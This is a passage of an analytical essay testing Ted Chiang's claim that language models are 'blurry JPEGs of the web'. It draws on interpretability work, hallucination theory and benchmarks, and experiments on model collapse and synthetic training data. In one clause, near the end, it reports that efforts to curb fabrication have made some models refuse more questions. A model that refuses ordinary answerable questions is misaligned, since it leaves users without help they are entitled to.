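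However, the way Claude calculates counts against Chiang's argument. A table of last digits covers all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 with only 100 entries, and a compressor saves space by finding regularities like this. Claude also uses the feature for 6 and 9 in text that contains no written sum. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and Claude predicts the year in a citation by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which would not happen if Claude were only looking up memorized sums.

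The study covers a few examples in one model, and the researchers say they have identified only part of the mechanism. The two paths also give only the rough size and last digit of a sum, which is not enough to determine the middle digits of a long one.

### Beyond arithmetic

Chiang's argument also assumes that a model's failure at arithmetic is evidence of how well it grasps other subjects. GPT-3's results make this doubtful. It answered 65.2 per cent of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, while the average applicant scored 57 per cent. But it could almost never spell a word backwards, which a child can do. A model can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people, so a score on one task, high or low, is weak evidence about another. GPT-3's success with analogies therefore doesn't show that it understood economics.

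Mathematics has since provided a harder test of Chiang's claim that a language model rephrases the web. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent examples. In one, researchers made progress with AI's help on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and computers have checked the results. The other is a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. No web page contained the new Navier–Stokes results, so they cannot be blurry copies of one. In *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin says he thinks the JPEG analogy left people poorly prepared for such advances. Still, mathematicians often build new proofs from known techniques, and developers train these models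 on much more than predicting text. The results show that models can go beyond paraphrase, but not that they learned to do so through compression alone.

### The illusion of understanding

Chiang considers whether arithmetic is a special case, but he thinks ChatGPT's good essays have a simpler explanation. He writes that "lossy compression looks smarter than lossless compression". Teachers do not count rote memorization as learning, so we assume that a program has learned something when it rewords its sources instead of quoting them.

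This is a good reason not to treat paraphrase as proof of understanding. But it doesn't show that understanding is missing, because a student who understood the material would also put it in her own words. A better test is a task that nobody could do by rewording an existing page.

Somers (2025), in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, also published in The New Yorker, describes a friend who was trying to turn on a playground sprinkler and found a maze of old pipes and valves in the utility shed. The friend sent ChatGPT a photograph. It identified the system and correctly suggested that a yellow valve near the bottom controlled the water. Presumably no page on the web described that shed, although plenty discuss such valves.

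Somers is a programmer who once shared Chiang's doubts. He discloses that he works for a trading firm that has invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. He accepts that an early ChatGPT was a blurry JPEG of the web, but thinks this is why the models have become more intelligent. He borrows the idea that understanding is compression from *What Is Thought?*, a 2003 book by the machine-learning researcher Eric Baum. If you plot people's shoe sizes against their heights, for example, a straight line summarizes all the points in two numbers and predicts the shoe size of someone new.

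Chiang reports Hutter's view that understanding a text allows the greatest compression, then argues that GPT-3 does not support it. Somers mistakenly attributes the view to Chiang himself. Baum's equation is also more convincing in one direction than in the other. Understanding a text helps a program compress it, but zip removes about 70 per cent of the Wikipedia file without understanding anything. The line through the shoe sizes makes useful predictions but does not explain why tall people have large feet. Whether a compressor understands a text therefore depends on which regularities it has found and what it can do with them.

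In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) asks whether models form representations or only look up stored responses, a narrower question that researchers can test. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, using it lets the system behave reliably in varied conditions, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

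One of Yetman's main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but 99.99 per cent of the model's moves were legal. The researchers then trained it again without a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. When they tested it on games that included the missing lines, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. A table of stored responses would have had no entries for many of the positions in those games.

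Yetman agrees with Chiang that language models are compressors, but thinks they could form representations by compressing. On this view, compressing text is compatible with learning something about its subject. Yetman takes no position on whether the representations amount to understanding, and warns that a model's behaviour alone cannot prove it has them.

### What the sceptics can still say

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that a model extrapolates from patterns in its training text, guided by the prompt, and that this is more than parroting but less than advanced reasoning. Their account fits GPT-3's arithmetic well, since GPT-3 could do sums it had not seen, but only up to a point. It fits models' mathematics in 2026 less easily, unless extrapolation can go much further than the word suggests.

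Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language (the words themselves) cannot learn meaning, which connects words to something outside language. Better test scores, including in arithmetic, do not answer this objection. But Yetman reports that Bender and Koller also claimed such a system would need to memorize infinitely many responses to deal coherently with unfamiliar input. The Othello experiment is evidence against that claim, at least for a small world with fixed rules.

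In his Atlantic essay *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (2026), Chiang calls the chatbot a "sentence-continuation machine" and compares it to a phone's predictive text. He also writes that language models will never be as reliable as conventional software, though they may be good enough to change how people do some work.

Recent tests support Chiang on reliability. Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

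Occasional slips would explain most of that fall. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The top models also answered at least one question correctly in every group of related questions, so their mistakes were on tasks they could do. People make such mistakes too, but calculators don't, and Chiang used the calculator as the standard in his argument.

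Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the scores do not show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these problems than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. But mistakes about pictures are poor evidence of what a model has learned from compressing text.

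## Invented facts and models trained on model output

Chiang calls ChatGPT's invented facts compression artifacts, which implies that the right answer was in the training text and was lost in compression. That must often be true, since models retain much less of an obscure book than of a famous one, but a model with unlimited capacity would also invent facts.

### Facts that appear once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model that has never read the date can only guess or admit that it doesn't know. They estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's finding that the share of items in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text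 concern people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of similar questions will be about people whose birthday never appears in it.

They call this share the singleton rate, s. If the training text contains N examples and every question has W possible wrong answers, then with at least 99 per cent probability the model's error rate is no lower than

s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers it rates above 1/W and the share of the training text those answers make up. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

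Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only one about that person. Then s is 0.2. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A well-calibrated model therefore gets at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8 per cent, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also proves that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20 per cent in the first case, so nobody could raise the minimum much. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a 2024 forerunner of the theorem also guarantees nothing once the training text is too large relative to the number of statements missing from it.

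The theorem applies to any training method, including one that stores every word. Compression can't be the cause of these errors, because the facts were never in the text. Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that fit Chiang's explanation better. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it will be wrong half the time if both are equally common. The information was in the text, but the model was too simple to use it. A model can also accurately reproduce a falsehood from its training text.

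All this concerns a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, partly to stop it from inventing things, and Kalai and colleagues blame the limited success of this training on the tests developers use. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 per cent confident, and taking off nine points for a mistake. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then expect to lose a point by answering, so it does better not to answer. Their argument rests on incentives, and a comparison of models trained under the two kinds of marking would strengthen it.

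### Declining to answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes how Claude adds numbers, also covers how it handles questions about people. It reports that Claude declines to answer by default, because a group of normally active features leads it to reply that it lacks the information. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this default and Claude answers. Claude declined when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, Claude answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

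The same thing can happen without any interference. If Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the familiarity alone can suppress the default, and Claude makes something up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found a matching pattern in several companies' models, which tended to decline questions about fictitious artworks and research papers but to make mistakes about real, obscure ones.

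A language model can answer that it doesn't know, which neither a JPEG decoder nor a photocopier can do. The decoder has to give every pixel some value, and the faulty Xerox machine could not leave a blank where a number was unclear. If the developer connects the model to a search engine, it can also look up the original text, something a JPEG decoder cannot do with the original image.

### How often models invent things

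Fan and colleagues measured how much searching helps. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and tested models on several hundred of them. Each conversation lasted three turns, and the models had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge opened the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, the judge instead counted any response that used a non-existent package or function. The table gives the hallucination rates for two models from late 2025.

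| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These rates are much higher than a user would normally see, because the questions favour obscure material and a claim fails if any detail goes beyond the source. The same kind of model does far better on easier tests. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with search answers 95.1 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They also report that the GPT-5 models' hallucination rate on long answers about well-documented topics can be as low as about 1 per cent, even without search.

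Search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On research papers, the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, and GPT's from 28.1 to 6.4. Search did less to stop the models from misreporting what a source contains, which still happened in 51.6 per cent of GPT's claims and 29.5 per cent of Claude's. This was partly because many papers are PDF files that the models could not open from the links they found. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when it requires answers that do not change over time.

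Newer models have improved unevenly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had complained of a factual error. But *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found little progress on a narrower problem, models recommending nonexistent software packages to programmers. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages that five recent models mentioned did not exist. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, had a rate of 3.6 per cent.

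Knowing more facts and declining at the right moment are also partly separate skills. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions without search and calculates a hallucination rate, which is how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest rate, 28 per cent, while Grok 4 got the most answers right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, at 68 per cent, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

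Chiang was unsure whether anyone could remove the fabrication and keep the harmless rewording. Developers have made much progress on this for well-documented subjects, where models still paraphrase freely and seldom invent facts, though some of this progress has made models refuse more questions. They have not succeeded for obscure subjects. The mistake about SimpleQA also shows why fabrication and rewording are hard to separate completely. A paraphrase has to use new words, and each one can add slightly to the source's meaning.

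### The prediction about GPT-4

Chiang predicted that OpenAI's staff would have "made every effort to exclude" text written by language models from GPT-4's training data. If they had, he wrote, they would unintentionally confirm that his analogy was useful.

OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five weeks later. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company declined to say how it had assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. It disclosed that the vast majority of the text from the first stage of training dated from before the end of September 2021. ChatGPT opened to the public fourteen months after that, so OpenAI had hardly any ChatGPT text to exclude. Outsiders don't know what it did about the output of earlier models, so they can't test the main part of the prediction.

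In the later stages of training, however, OpenAI deliberately used model output to reduce the fabrication that Chiang expected generated text to make worse. It had GPT-4 list the invented claims in its own answers and rewrite the answers without them. It then used the pairs of original and rewritten answers to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's answers during training.

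### Model collapse

Chiang's worry about copies of copies has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose you draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve like the one that describes people's heights. You use their mean and variance (a measure of spread) to define a new bell curve, draw 100 numbers from that, and so on. The variance of a sample around its own mean is on average 1 per cent smaller than that of the curve it came from, because the mean shifts towards whatever numbers were drawn. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 per cent, of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13 per cent.

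Rare things disappear first. If one text in a thousand mentions a certain subject, there is a 90 per cent chance that a random sample of 100 texts won't mention it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. The effect depends heavily on sample size. With a million numbers per round instead of 100, the curve would lose only about 0.01 per cent of its variance in 100 rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed something similar in a real language model. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original articles in each round, the models degraded much less.

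Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody trains models by throwing away all the earlier data. When they added each generation's output to the human text instead of replacing that text, the models did not collapse. Similarly, in the bell curve example, if each round keeps all the earlier numbers and adds 100 new ones, the expected variance never falls below about 98 per cent of its original value. The real web is closer to this case, since old pages mostly survive when new ones appear. It may still fill up with poor text, as Chiang predicted, but the good text would still exist and only be harder to find.

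In the January 2026 version of *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026), the computer scientist Hector Zenil made the much stronger argument that a model must degenerate as the share of fresh outside data in its training approaches zero. A later revision drops this claim. Suppose each new model is a mixture of real data and its predecessor's output. If the share of real data is one half, one third, one quarter and so on in successive rounds, it shrinks towards zero, but the model still converges on the truth because the small corrections add up. If the shares are the squares of those fractions, they shrink too fast, and half of the original error remains forever.

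The revision keeps the more modest point that a model trained only to imitate its own output can at best copy itself exactly, so any improvement has to come from somewhere else. Zenil gives examples of where it might come from. A chess program can generate all its own practice games, but the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof even if the model gave it a high probability.

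### Why selected output can be better than its source

If a model solves a hard mathematics problem in one attempt out of ten, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one of 50 attempts will be right. A program that checks the answers can discard the wrong ones, so the developer can train the next model only on solutions with correct answers. The checker adds information that the model did not have, about 3.3 bits when it picks out the one right attempt in ten. Selection doesn't help with photocopies, because finding the best of ten means comparing them with the original, and anyone who has the original can copy it again instead.

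The Chinese company DeepSeek described such a process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had a model attempt problems many times, kept only the correct answers, and trained on about 600,000 of these examples. It also used them to train smaller models to reason. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. For a history essay, the checker is usually another model, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

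Training on reworded text, a blurry copy in Chiang's terms, can help too, which is more surprising because rewording adds no facts. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. Training on a mixture of the originals and the rewritten pages was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported a similar result in *Kimi K2* (2025). A model that read the same text ten times got about 24 per cent of SimpleQA right, while one that read ten different rewordings once each got about 29 per cent. Rewordings probably make it harder for a model to memorize the sentences and easier to learn what they have in common.

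In July 2026, model output became the subject of a diplomatic quarrel. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on the output of Claude Fable 5, a practice called distillation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that experts doubted this because Claude Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks. But both sides assumed that training on one model's text can improve another model.

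Shevlin considers Chiang's prediction the essay's clearest failure. He wrote in June 2026 that within a couple of years developers were "routinely" using generated text in both early and later stages of training, and that careful tests showed it could improve performance. He credits Chiang with foreseeing the flood of poor generated text online. Shevlin's criticism is fair about where the industry went but slightly too harsh on the prediction itself, because Chiang was predicting what OpenAI would do with GPT-4, and his claim about careless copying holds up well in the experiments on model collapse.

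### Chiang's own condition

Chiang wrote that the JPEG analogy "will no longer be applicable" once models' output is as good as their input. He proposed a company's willingness to train a new model on an older model's text as a practical sign of this, and suspected that reaching that point would take a major breakthrough.

By that sign, developers met the condition some time ago. But the sign is less reliable than Chiang assumed, because text can be useful for training without being trustworthy. A reworded web page repeats the original's errors, and a developer who keeps one in ten of a model's solutions isn't claiming that the other nine are correct.

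If the condition is about the quality of the text itself, whether it is met depends on the subject. In mathematics, models have produced proofs that were not in their training text, and computers have checked them. On obscure points of law, medicine and research, the best configuration Fan and colleagues tested went beyond its sources in about three claims out of ten, so in those subjects the input is still better than the output.
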